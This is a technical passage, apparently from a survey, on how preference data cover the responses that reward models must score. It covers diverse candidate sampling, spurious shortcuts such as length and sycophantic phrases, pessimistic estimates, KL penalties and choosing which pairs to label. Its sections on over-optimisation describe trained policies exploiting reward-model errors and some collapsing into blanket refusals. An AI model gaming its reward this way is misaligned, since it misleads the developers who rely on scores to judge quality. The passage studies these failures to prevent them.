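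### Negatively correlated sampling

Most developers generate candidates independently. They send the same prompt to a model several times, or to several models, so each response tends to be a typical one. Zhang and colleagues propose *negatively correlated sampling*, in which the presence of one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. Their version needs only a change of prompt:

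1. The developer asks one model to write all four responses in a single output, with the instruction to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and a marker at the start of each.
2. The model writes the responses in order, so the earlier ones are part of its input when it writes the later ones. After a secular response, the instruction makes another secular response less likely.
3. The developer splits the output at the markers and shows the four responses to an annotator, who picks one.
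4. Pairing the chosen response with each of the other three gives three comparisons for training.

Although the instruction does not mention either of the two dimensions, the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented response rose from 30% to 53%.

To test whether this helps training, Zhang and colleagues took about 5,500 prompts from PRISM and made three datasets that differed only in the source of the candidate responses. Instead of human annotators, a GPT-4o judge picked the candidate that best expressed one of the four values. They trained two Llama models on these choices with four methods, and the same judge compared each trained model's responses with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means training had no effect. The table gives the win rates for the larger model and traditional values.

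| Method | Independent responses from one model | PRISM's own responses, from 21 models | Negatively correlated responses from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten chosen responses as examples in the prompt | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| Fine-tuning on chosen responses | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with the judge's scores | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |

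Using 21 models instead of one made little difference, because the models tended to produce the same kinds of response. Across four values, four methods and two models, negatively correlated sampling beat both alternatives in 31 of 32 cases. The exception was steering the smaller model towards survival values with examples in the prompt. Gains were smaller for secular-rational values, which the models already expressed. For those values, DPO on the larger model reached 64% with negatively correlated sampling, against 51% and 52% with the other two datasets.

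Some of the reinforcement learning results are harder to compare because the penalty for drifting from the original model varied. Without strong penalties, models trained for survival or traditional values on independent candidates tended to collapse into refusals, and some answered "no" to almost everything. For the larger model trained for traditional values, the penalty was the same in the first and third columns, so comparing 61.6% with 79.4% is fair.

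The prompts and the judge stayed the same, so the experiment isolates the effect of the candidates. Its results probably overstate what human choices would achieve, because a judge that considers only one value gives a much cleaner signal than people who also care whether an answer is correct and well written.

Zhang and colleagues also used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of human choices. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators saw three negatively correlated responses and one default response. In later turns, all four were negatively correlated.

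| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

A developer can measure how much people disagree about a prompt if ten or more annotators judge it, but cannot do so with HH-RLHF or PRISM. More data per person also helps to estimate how much weight each person gives to different features. Chen and colleagues found that people in PRISM differed consistently in the weight they gave to length and several other features, but there were too few data to estimate each person's weights well. Adding personal information improved predictions of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's pooled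 choices improved them by 1.11 points.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses data from 200 Community Alignment annotators, with a median of 225 pairs each, and reports that PRISM has an order of magnitude less data per person. If a study finds no personal differences in PRISM, the small amount of data per person could be the reason.

### What the two value dimensions leave untested

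Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that two dimensions do not capture all the variation in human values. They use these two to argue that if candidate responses lack variety even on dimensions where people are known to differ, the datasets are inadequate for learning diverse preferences. That argument is sound, but better coverage of these two dimensions does not imply better coverage of accuracy, caution or length. A model instructed to represent diverse values may produce four responses that are equally long and equally cautious. Because the same model writes all four, they may also share the same factual mistakes.

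The coverage figures also count each value separately. A set covers traditional values if it contains at least one traditional response, however else that response differs from the others. If traditional responses tend to be warmer in tone, the data can't separate a preference for traditional values from a preference for warmth. The figures also don't show how many sets have a response that is, for example, both traditional and self-expressive, so they can't be used to judge how well the data could reveal interactions between the two dimensions.

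The dimensions also explained less about everyday requests than about the survey questions they came from. Inglehart and Welzel found that the dimensions explained differences between countries in answers about religion or national pride. The dimensions did not explain differences between countries in choices on the 60 chatbot prompts, although people within countries differed. Participants may have been choosing partly on properties that nobody had labelled.

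### Shortcuts in the data

When an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the preferred answer, a reward model can learn to score that feature instead of whatever made the answer better. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a version of HH-RLHF with a sycophantic phrase deliberately added to the start of 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones. A reward model that scored only the phrase, and guessed when both responses or neither had it, would rank 80% of these pairs correctly. Its accuracy would fall to 50% on the paper's test pairs, where the phrase is equally common in chosen and rejected responses.

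Shortcuts also arise by accident. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on each of three public datasets to score answers to questions about images. The models correctly ranked 91.4% of held-out pairs from the same dataset. Removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, so the text alone predicted the choice almost as well. On pairs from the other datasets, the models trained with images averaged 68.1%.

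POVID, one of the three datasets, pairs good answers with rejected versions that contain inserted false details, often unrelated to the question. A reward model could therefore identify the rejected answer by its irrelevant details, without checking anything against the image. One reward model ranked every held-out POVID pair correctly but scored 47.8%, worse than chance, on one of the other datasets.

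Li and colleagues balanced the test pairs so that the chosen answer was no more likely to be longer than the rejected one. The text-only models remained nearly as accurate, so length was not the main cause of their accuracy. But the training pairs contained some information about images. Giving more weight to pairs where a text-only model failed raised average accuracy on other datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%, without any new data.

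*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) summarises theoretical work that identifies two sources of reliance on irrelevant features. Preferred responses may have more of the irrelevant feature on average, or the feature may correlate with the ones that matter. The second source is the same small-eigenvalue problem, with an irrelevant feature in place of a second objective.

It is often unclear whether a feature is irrelevant. Chen and colleagues compared PRISM responses to the same prompt, adjusting for which model had written them. A one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher out of 100, a larger difference than for any other feature they measured. Relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.7 more points, lists and headings with 1.9 more, and cautious phrases with almost no difference. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with 2.1 fewer points.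 In a survey before the conversations, participants had reported how much they valued attributes such as factuality and safety, but the survey did not cover length, formatting or refusals.

Participants saw longer responses as more factual. They may have mistaken length for accuracy, or the longer responses may have contained more facts. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in other conversations, which shows that some people cared about length itself.

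Removing the association between length and reward can make a reward model less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected responses weakened this association but lowered overall accuracy. The failure rate more than doubled on prompts where annotators had good reason to want the longer response. The paper also argues that a reward model corrected for length can come to rely more on related features, such as sycophancy or a confident tone.

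Tests of reward models can contain the same shortcuts as training data. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches text for features that predict labels, and applies it to RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses. In the safety part, every response with a certain kind of apologetic refusal had the same label. In another part, most of the strongest predictors of rejected responses were length and formatting features. A reward model could score well on these parts by counting words or recognising apologies. The program found no such features in the part that tests precise instruction-following, although its list of candidate features may not have included them.

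### Which attributes decide the choices

Developers usually look for features they already suspect in preference data, such as length. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) extracts features without a predefined list. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a text's numerical representation as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. A person can name many of these features. For example, an earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, includes the feature "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers".

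The method separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. In the earlier version, five to ten features accounted for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. People may care about only a few things, or the paired responses may differ in only a few ways. The choices alone are not enough to tell which, because annotators could not express preferences about properties that never varied.

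Good coverage can also reveal preferences that a developer does not want to reinforce. Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. The pairs covered refusal well enough to measure this preference. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% with no loss of general performance, so the problem was the labels rather than the choice of pairs.

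Annotators' explanations also provide evidence of coverage. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that 49% of its annotators' written justifications contain words associated with correctness, 50% with coherence, and 31% with verbosity.

HelpSteer2 annotators rarely mention tone, fairness or safety when explaining their choices. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compares their explanations with what PRISM participants wrote in a survey about AI. Words about tone appear in 3.6% of the HelpSteer2 records and 25.5% of the PRISM ones, words about fairness in 0.7% and 11.5%, and words about safety in 2.5% and 10.7%. Keyword counts are crude, and people may write about fairness in a survey without needing it in an ordinary request. But if so few HelpSteer2 explanations mention fairness, probably few of the pairs differ in it, and a reward model trained on them will have little evidence about how much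 fairness should count.

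## What happens when a policy leaves the covered region

A reward model can predict annotators' choices well on its training data and still give a policy misleading rewards. As training changes the policy, the reward model scores responses that are less and less like those annotators compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* uses the term *reward-model generalization gap* for the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training data and on the optimised policy's responses.

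Poor coverage matters because optimisation favours responses with high scores, including those scored high by mistake. Suppose a policy can choose among 100 responses. Ninety are good, with a true score of 1, and the data cover them well enough for the reward model to estimate each score with a standard error of 0.1. The other ten are poor, with a true score of 0, and they rarely appear in comparisons, so their standard error is 2. The highest-scoring good response will get about 1.25, and each poor response has a 27% chance of beating that. If the errors are independent, a policy that picks the top score will pick a poor response about 95% of the time, even though the reward model is accurate for 90 of the 100.

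### Over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* occurs when a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while the true quality of its responses falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) ran the standard experiment, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* summarises. They replaced the human annotators with a large "gold" reward model, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that the gap between the two scores measures how far a policy exploits quirks of the smaller model. As optimisation continued, the gold score eventually fell, both with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

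*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that over-optimisation can persist even with unlimited comparisons of the initial policy's responses. Training finds the reward model that best fits preferences among those responses. Unless the model can represent people's preferences exactly, that fit will usually not be the best one for the responses the policy produces later. For example, suppose people prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, and the initial policy writes 50 to 200 words. A reward model that is linear in length can rank all the training pairs correctly, but it will then score a 2,000-word answer above a 300-word one.

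### One misleading comparison

A reward model can also fail when its form is correct. Zhu and colleagues prove this using an example with four possible responses and a weighted-sum reward. In a concrete version, the two features that matter are whether an answer about the painkiller is wrong (weight −1) and whether it is neatly formatted (weight 0.1). Of n comparisons, n − 1 are between the two wrong answers, A and B, and the other is between B and the plain correct answer, C. No comparison includes D, the best answer.

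| Answer | Wrong | Formatted | True score | Learned score if annotator picks C over B | Learned score if annotator picks B over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 | −1.36 | 1.46 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1.46 | 1.36 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The learned scores are for large n. The many comparisons of A with B determine the weight on formatting accurately, but the weight on being wrong depends on a single choice. Training moves that weight in the direction of the choice until the weight vector reaches the maximum length the theorem allows.

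Under the Bradley–Terry model, the annotator picks B over C with probability σ(−1), or 27%. When that happens, a greedy policy, which always gives the response with the highest score, answers with A. A's true score is 1.0 below D's, so the average loss is about 0.27 however large n is. The theorem gives a looser bound, an average loss of at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

The example depends on having only one comparison between a wrong and a right answer as n grows. If such pairs made up a fixed 0.1% of the data, a million comparisons would include 1,000 of them, and the error would disappear.

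### Pessimism and the concentrability coefficient

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is a *pessimistic* estimate, which lowers a response's score according to how uncertain it is:

pessimistic score = learned score − f × √((φ − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − v))

Here φ is the response's feature vector, v is the feature vector of a reference response, and Σ is the matrix that measures directional coverage. The factor f comes from the bound on the error in the weights and shrinks as 1/√n. The square root is large when the response differs from the reference in a direction that the data cover poorly.

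In the example, Σ has an eigenvalue of 1/n for wrongness and (n − 1)/n for formatting. With C as the reference and f = 3/√n, the table shows the result for n = 10,000 when the single comparison is misleading.

| Answer | Learned score | Penalty | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.46 | 3.00 | −1.54 |
| B | 1.36 | 3.00 | −1.64 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The policy now picks D, which no annotator compared with anything. D differs from C only in formatting, and the comparisons of A with B measure the value of formatting. The penalty on A and B stays near 3 however large n becomes, because only one comparison gives information about wrongness. The penalty on D shrinks as 1/√n. With fewer than about 900 comparisons, the penalty on D would exceed 0.1 and the policy would pick C instead, which is only 0.1 worse.

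The *concentrability coefficient* measures how well the data cover the best policy. With an invertible Σ, it is

‖Σ^(−1/2) (E[φ(best response)] − v)‖

where E is the average over prompts. In words, it is the distance between the best policy's average features and the reference, with poorly covered directions counting for more. It is close to 1 for D in the example. Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy's loss is at most this coefficient times the bound on the error in the weights, up to a constant. The data need to cover the best policy's responses relative to the reference, but they can leave bad responses uncovered, because the penalty keeps the policy away from them. A greedy policy without the penalty needs good coverage of every response that could get a high score by mistake.

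A poor choice of reference can make the policy do worse. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, but in their example that is B. With B as the reference, the penalty is almost zero for A and about 3 each for C and D. The policy then picks A whichever way the single comparison goes, and loses 1.0 every time instead of 27% of the time. A safer choice is the average feature vector of an existing policy that behaves acceptably. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that with this reference, one version of pessimism has a high probability of giving a policy at least as good as the existing one, however poor the coverage.

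Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward is a neural network. Developers use rougher substitutes. *PIRA* (2025), a paper on reward model training, lists ensembles of reward models, weight averaging across several networks, uncertainty estimates, and penalties that keep the policy close to the preference data. Joint training on attribute scores is another defence.

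### Why a penalty on drift is not enough

The most common substitute for pessimism is a penalty for drifting from the initial policy, usually β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the initial one. Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a justification for this penalty. However, the KL penalty depends on how likely the initial policy was to give a response, while pessimism depends on how much information the comparisons provide about that response.

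Suppose the initial policy gives each of the four answers a quarter of the time, the single comparison is misleading, and β is 1. The trained policy then gives A or B 80% of the time, and the average true score falls from −0.45 to −0.74. This happens even though the trained policy stays close to the initial one, with a KL divergence of about 0.19.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove a similar result for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and two of its variants. Their example has three responses with rewards between 0 and 1. The data cover the best response well, but a poor response appears only once and wins that comparison by chance. With a probability of roughly 10% or more, the trained policy's reward is more than 0.15 below the best achievable, regardless of the dataset's size or the penalty's strength.

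Rashidinejad and Tian also describe the reverse failure, in which a good response appears rarely and loses by chance. Training can then damage an initial policy that was already the best available. Pessimism doesn't prevent this, because it lowers the scores of all poorly covered responses, including good ones. They therefore combine a form of pessimism with a procedure that reduces the influence of untrustworthy comparisons by adjusting their labels during training. Their method beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated chatbot benchmark, but a general benchmark doesn't measure how much of the gain came from avoiding these two failures.

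### Offline and online methods

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares the coverage that different training methods need. *Offline contrastive* methods such as DPO adjust the policy using only the responses in the dataset. *Online* methods follow the usual pipeline, which samples new responses from the policy during training and scores them with a reward model, without collecting new human labels.

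Song and colleagues measure coverage by the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). Here π(y) is the probability that a policy gives response y to a prompt, and π_ref(y) is the same probability under the initial policy, which they assume generated the data. *Global coverage* means that this ratio stays below some constant for every possible policy and response. *Local coverage* requires this bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the initial one.

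Song et al. prove that offline contrastive methods need global coverage. Their counterexample has three responses, and the initial policy only gives the first two. DPO represents a response's reward, up to a constant, as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the initial policy. Suppose β is 0.1 and DPO's implied reward for each of the first two responses is 0.01 too low. The probability of each is then e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of what it should be. The remaining 10% goes to the third response, which never appears in the data. The implied rewards are nearly perfect on the data, but the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy is infinite. Rashidinejad and Tian object that this kind of failure relies on an event whose probability approaches zero, and they give a three-response example that avoids that problem.

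Local coverage is enough for online methods if the reward model's scores are bounded. If every score lies between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence from the initial policy is at most 2R/β. The KL penalty enforces this limit because training applies it to responses sampled from the current policy, including ones missing from the dataset. Song and colleagues show that the loss is then at most of order C√ε, where C is the local coverage constant and ε is the reward model's mean squared error on the initial policy's responses. The bound for DPO has the same form, with the global constant in place of C.

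Neither constant is small in practice. The global constant is finite because a language model gives every response some probability. But if a response has 100 tokens (word pieces) and the initial policy gives each a probability of one half, the ratio for a policy that always writes that response is 2^100, or about 10^30. For an online method with R = 1 and β = 0.1, the ratio can still reach e^20, or about 485 million. The theorem explains why online methods are safer than offline ones, but it doesn't guarantee the safety of a typical online method.

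Song and colleagues tested the idea by adding to DPO a KL penalty computed on freshly sampled responses. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49, and the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the reference summaries rose from 44% to 51%.

Their ratios treat each response separately, much as combination coverage treats each profile, but shared features can make up for a missing response. In another of their examples, three responses have feature vectors (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Comparisons of the first two are enough to rank all three, since the third lies further along the same line. If annotators prefer the second to the first, the third must be better still, and DPO can correctly raise the third's probability and lower the other two's. As with unseen profiles, this works only if the reward is a weighted sum of the features.

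### New comparisons from the current policy

Another option is to shift the reward model's coverage toward the policy's current outputs, which can be done without new labels. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model partway through training, giving more weight to old pairs that the current policy is more likely to produce. They also measure drift from the latest policy instead of the original one. On a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, a larger reward model scored the policy's summaries above the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for standard training.

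Much of that gain may have come from the change in the drift penalty. In a separate comparison with a single training run per method, standard training reached 59.6%. Changing only the drift penalty raised this to 67.5%, and also retraining the reward model raised it to 68.6% after one round and 71.7% after two. To keep the estimates stable, Ackermann and colleagues also had to make the weights nearly equal by raising them to the power 0.001. A pair that should have counted a million times as much as another then counts only about 1.4% more. If no annotator has compared a certain kind of response, the data contains no pairs of that kind to reweight.

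Collecting new labels avoids this problem. Xiong and colleagues describe a loop that several developers already follow in some form. After each round of training, the developer samples new pairs, with at least one response in each pair from the new policy. Annotators compare the responses, and the developer trains again on the old and new comparisons together. The developers of Llama 2, an open-weight language model, started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons, kept them in the training data throughout, and typically ran such a loop weekly.

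The loop corrects the error in the four-answer example if annotators compare the policy's new answer with a correct one. After the misleading comparison, the policy answers with A, so A appears in the new comparisons. If annotators compare A with the plain correct answer C, they pick C 71% of the time, and 20 such comparisons give C a majority more than 95% of the time. But if the developer samples both responses from the new policy, annotators will compare A with A, or with B if the policy's answers still vary a little. Both A and B are wrong, so these choices provide no information about the weight on wrongness.

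In Xiong and colleagues' theory, the second response in each new pair can come from a reference policy if the existing data cover both that policy and the best policy well. Otherwise it must come from a separate exploring policy, chosen so that its responses differ from the main policy's in the directions where the reward is most uncertain. For a weighted-sum reward, the number of very uncertain pairs is limited. With 20 features, feature differences of length at most 1 and a standard regularisation term, fewer than 460 pairs can each be more than half as uncertain as a pair in a direction without any data. Neural reward models have no such simple limit unless their scores also have a low-dimensional structure.

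New comparisons also provide little information about responses the policy has stopped giving. If an early error made the policy drop a good kind of answer, later pairs sampled from that policy will rarely include it, so annotators get few chances to correct the error.

### When the objective weights change

Preference data with enough coverage for one set of objective weights may not have enough for another, because changing the weights can move the best response to a different region. For example, a chatbot might answer a question about painkillers directly or refer the user to a pharmacist. Annotators judge accuracy and caution separately, so the developer can learn a score for each. In 99% of the pairs, they compare a direct answer with a vague one that scores zero on both objectives. In the other 1%, they compare a referral with the vague answer. Each type of answer has its own feature,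 and the vague answer is the reference.

| Answer | Accuracy | Caution | Total with weights 3/4 and 1/4 | Total with weights 1/4 and 3/4 | Concentrability coefficient if this is the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Referral | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 10 |

When accuracy has most of the weight, the direct answer is best and the data cover it well. Reversing the weights makes the referral best and raises the coefficient tenfold. The bound on the loss is proportional to the coefficient divided by √n, so the same guarantee takes about 99 times as many comparisons. A developer who wants to offer users every weighting needs adequate coverage of the best response under each one. Running the collection loop with only the first weighting would not help much, because a policy trained for accuracy would mostly add to the direct answers already in the data.

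*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that if two weightings have different best responses, a policy trained on the first weighting with a weak enough KL penalty does worse under the second than a system that chooses its response after learning the new weights. However, such a system needs reliable scores in whatever region the new weights favour.

Some systems already change the objective weights during or after training. *MATO* (2026) describes one that starts from a user's chosen weights and adjusts them while it writes a response, increasing the weight on whichever objectives it has neglected. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) changes the weights during training. In its experiments, training for accuracy and training for clarity changed the model in similar ways, while training for conciseness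 had a different effect. Shifting weight from accuracy to clarity may therefore keep a policy in much the same region, whereas shifting it to conciseness is more likely to move the policy to a different one.

There is very little direct evidence on how much this matters for reward models. The theory predicts that errors will grow as the weights move away from those that shaped the data, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 that measure this are hard to find. An experiment could measure it by collecting comparisons under one weighting, optimising policies for a range of others, and having people judge how far each policy's true quality falls short of its score.

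### Robot reward models that score failures highly

Robotics provides recent evidence of what happens when training data leave out a whole kind of behaviour. Public robot datasets consist almost entirely of successful attempts, because failures are costly or dangerous to collect and developers usually filter them out. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, tested three reward models that score, from video, how well a robot carries out an instruction. The first was trained on successful attempts and artificially altered versions of them, the second was GPT-5 prompted to assess each frame, and the third was a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict task progress.

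The researchers compared the models' rankings with those of people who had watched the same robots. For picking up and placing objects, the models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs as people did. For using tools, they matched people on only 52% to 62% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The errors tended to favour the robot. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it down without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave the attempt high scores. In the training data, visible progress goes with success, so a model can learn to reward progress without learning to penalise collisions. This is the same problem as in the four-answer example, where almost no comparisons involve the feature that matters most.

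Tian and colleagues gave GPT-5 examples of failures in its prompt. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a score for each moment of the failed attempt improved it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gains could be smaller on new tasks. The drop in accuracy from simple to complex tasks could have causes other than a lack of failure examples, such as details that are hard to see on video. Tian and colleagues reply that human evaluators could judge the attempts without touch or force sensors, so limited observation cannot fully explain why the models gave failures high scores.

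They also consider whether better uncertainty estimates could replace the missing data, as pessimism would suggest. They argue that it is extremely difficult to work out how often a model will mistake a failure for a success from successful examples alone. A pessimistic penalty has a similar weakness, because it can lower a failed attempt's score only if the model's features distinguish that attempt from the successful ones in the data.

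## Choosing which pairs to label

Generating a response costs far less than having a person compare two. Developers can therefore generate many more responses than they could afford to label, estimate how informative each pair would be, and send annotators only the most useful pairs. Ge and colleagues' bounds suggest that, in theory, choosing which pairs to label can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. In practice, the saving depends on the selection rule, the features and the pool of candidates.

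### Selection as an algorithm

Statisticians call this problem optimal experimental design. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, a typical procedure has six steps:

1. Generate several responses to each of many prompts, and describe each response with a feature vector.
2. For every candidate pair, compute the feature difference x, and use the current reward model to estimate p, the probability that an annotator will pick the first response.
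3. Compute what the pair would add to the information matrix, p(1 − p) x xᵀ.
4. Add this to M, the information matrix for the pairs selected so far, and score the result with a criterion.
5. Select the pair that improves the criterion most, update M, and repeat until the batch is full.
6. Collect the labels, retrain the reward model, and start again with better estimates of p.

The criterion turns the matrix into a single number so the developer can rank the pairs. *D-optimal* designs maximise the determinant of M, which is the product of its eigenvalues and is therefore zero if the data don't cover some direction at all. *A-optimal* designs minimise the trace of M⁻¹. M⁻¹ is approximately the covariance matrix of the errors in the weights, so its trace is approximately the sum of the variances of the individual weights.

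For example, suppose the developer has selected a first pair in which one answer is accurate and detailed and the other is neither, so the feature difference is (1, 1). The developer has no estimate of the weights yet and therefore sets p to 1/2 for every pair. The table compares three options for the second pair.

| Second pair | Feature difference | Determinant of M | Trace of M⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
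| Another accurate, detailed answer against one that is neither | (1, 1) | 0 | infinite |
| An accurate answer against a wrong one, equally detailed | (1, 0) | 1/16 | 12 |
| An accurate, brief answer against a wrong, detailed one | (1, −1) | 1/4 | 4 |

(1, −1) is the better second pair by both criteria. The original pair gives information only about the sum of the two weights, and (1, −1) adds information about their difference. With 100 annotators on each pair, the standard error of each weight would be about 0.14. With (1, 0) as the second pair, it would be 0.20 for accuracy and 0.28 for detail.

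The criteria can also disagree. Suppose M has 1 unit of information about accuracy and 4 about detail, and the next pair can add either 1 unit about accuracy or 9 about detail. The accuracy pair would raise the determinant from 4 to 8 and the detail pair would raise it to 13, so a D-optimal rule picks the detail pair. The accuracy pair would lower the sum of the variances from 1.25 to 0.75 and the detail pair would lower it only to 1.08, so an A-optimal rule picks the accuracy pair. Changing the units of an attribute can also change the A-optimal choice, but not the D-optimal choice, because it multiplies every determinant by the same factor.

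Finding the best possible batch is computationally intractable, which is why the procedure adds one pair at a time. Each new pair multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p) xᵀM⁻¹x

where xᵀM⁻¹x is the variance of the current estimate of the pair's score gap. The D-optimal rule therefore picks pairs whose gaps are poorly estimated, unless the outcome is nearly certain. Guo, Dy and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons*, note that this greedy method achieves at least 63% of the largest possible increase in the logarithm of the determinant. They also found a way to compute the gains faster, by transforming the features so that each pair's gain depends only on the distance between its two items. Their program selected from more than 100 million pairs in under an hour, where a simple version would have taken more than ten days. However, their criterion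 leaves out the factor p(1 − p).

### Why the most uncertain pair may not be the most informative

A simpler rule, *entropy sampling*, selects the pairs for which the reward model's prediction is closest to 50:50. However, a prediction can be close to 50:50 because the two responses hardly differ.

Suppose a single attribute has a true weight of 1 and the developer can choose how much the two responses differ in it. If they differ by x, one comparison provides x²p(1 − p) units of information about the weight, where p is the probability that the labeler prefers the first response.

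| Difference x (also the score gap) | Share picking the better response | Information per comparison | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.002 | about 40,000 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 230 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | 350 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.02 | 4,700 |

A label provides the most information about the weight when the score gap is about 2.4, where 92% of annotators pick the better response. When x is 0.1, the vote would be nearly even for any moderate weight, so it provides little evidence about which weight is correct. When x is 8, almost everyone would pick the better response whether the weight were 0.7 or 1.5. A different true weight changes the best x, but the best score gap is still about 2.4.

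When responses differ in several attributes, a pair can have a large feature difference and still split the vote evenly. If accuracy and caution have equal weights, feature differences of (3, −3) and (0.1, −0.1) both give a 50:50 vote, so entropy sampling ranks the two pairs equally. But the first pair provides 900 times as much information about the difference between the two weights.

The figure of 2.4 assumes that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If 5% of the choices are careless clicks, a gap of 2.4 looks like 2.15, and a gap of 4 looks like 3.1. Careless clicks distort smaller gaps less, and a gap of 1.5 still provides 76% of the maximum information.

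### Tests on reward models

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compared two versions of D-optimal selection with six other rules. One version scored each new batch on its own, and the other also accounted for the pairs already labelled. The other rules included entropy sampling, picking the pairs with the largest predicted score gaps, and maximising the determinant without the factor p(1 − p).

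The prompts came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, and three language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B) generated the responses. The training data had 40,000 prompts with ten responses each. In every round, the researchers drew 500 prompts and 20,000 candidate pairs, then used each rule to select 125 to 1,000 of those pairs for labeling. An existing reward model labeled the pairs in place of human annotators. The researchers then retrained a small neural network that scored fixed embeddings of the responses. They tested how well it ranked 500 responses to each test prompt, and how good its top-ranked response was.

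Both D-optimal versions did better than the other rules on both datasets and varied less between runs. The results are learning curves, so there is no single figure for the number of labels saved. D-optimal selection worked better with smaller batches, probably because the estimates of p were then more up to date.

Shen and colleagues also allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts. This improved every rule in most cases and helped entropy sampling most. This may be because such responses usually differ in many features, so an even prediction is less often a sign of two near-identical responses. These comparisons require scores to be comparable across prompts, and annotators may find it hard to judge a cooking answer against a legal one.

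The experiment measured one overall score and did not test whether the selected pairs improved estimates of how annotators trade off objectives. The method also takes its feature differences from the last hidden layer of the reward network, which can merge attributes that increased together in the early batches. The D-optimal rule would then not prioritize pairs that separate them. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on informative features.

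### Choosing pairs for the final policy

D-optimal and A-optimal designs aim for accurate weights, but some errors in the weights hardly affect the policy. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derive a criterion for policies trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The developer chooses how often to sample each pair so as to minimise

trace(F Σ⁻¹)

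where Σ is the average of x xᵀ over the sampled pairs. For a weighted-sum score, F is the covariance matrix of the features of the best policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. If the best policy's responses hardly vary in some direction, F is small there, and the criterion spends few comparisons on it.

Suppose the best policy's responses have a variance of 1 in accuracy and 0.01 in tone, and the two responses in each available pair differ by one unit in only one of these. D-optimal and A-optimal designs would both split the comparisons equally between accuracy and tone if every vote were close to 50:50. The policy-based criterion assigns 91% of the comparisons to accuracy and 9% to tone. This lowers the trace from 2.02 to 1.21, so the same guarantee for the policy takes 40% fewer comparisons.

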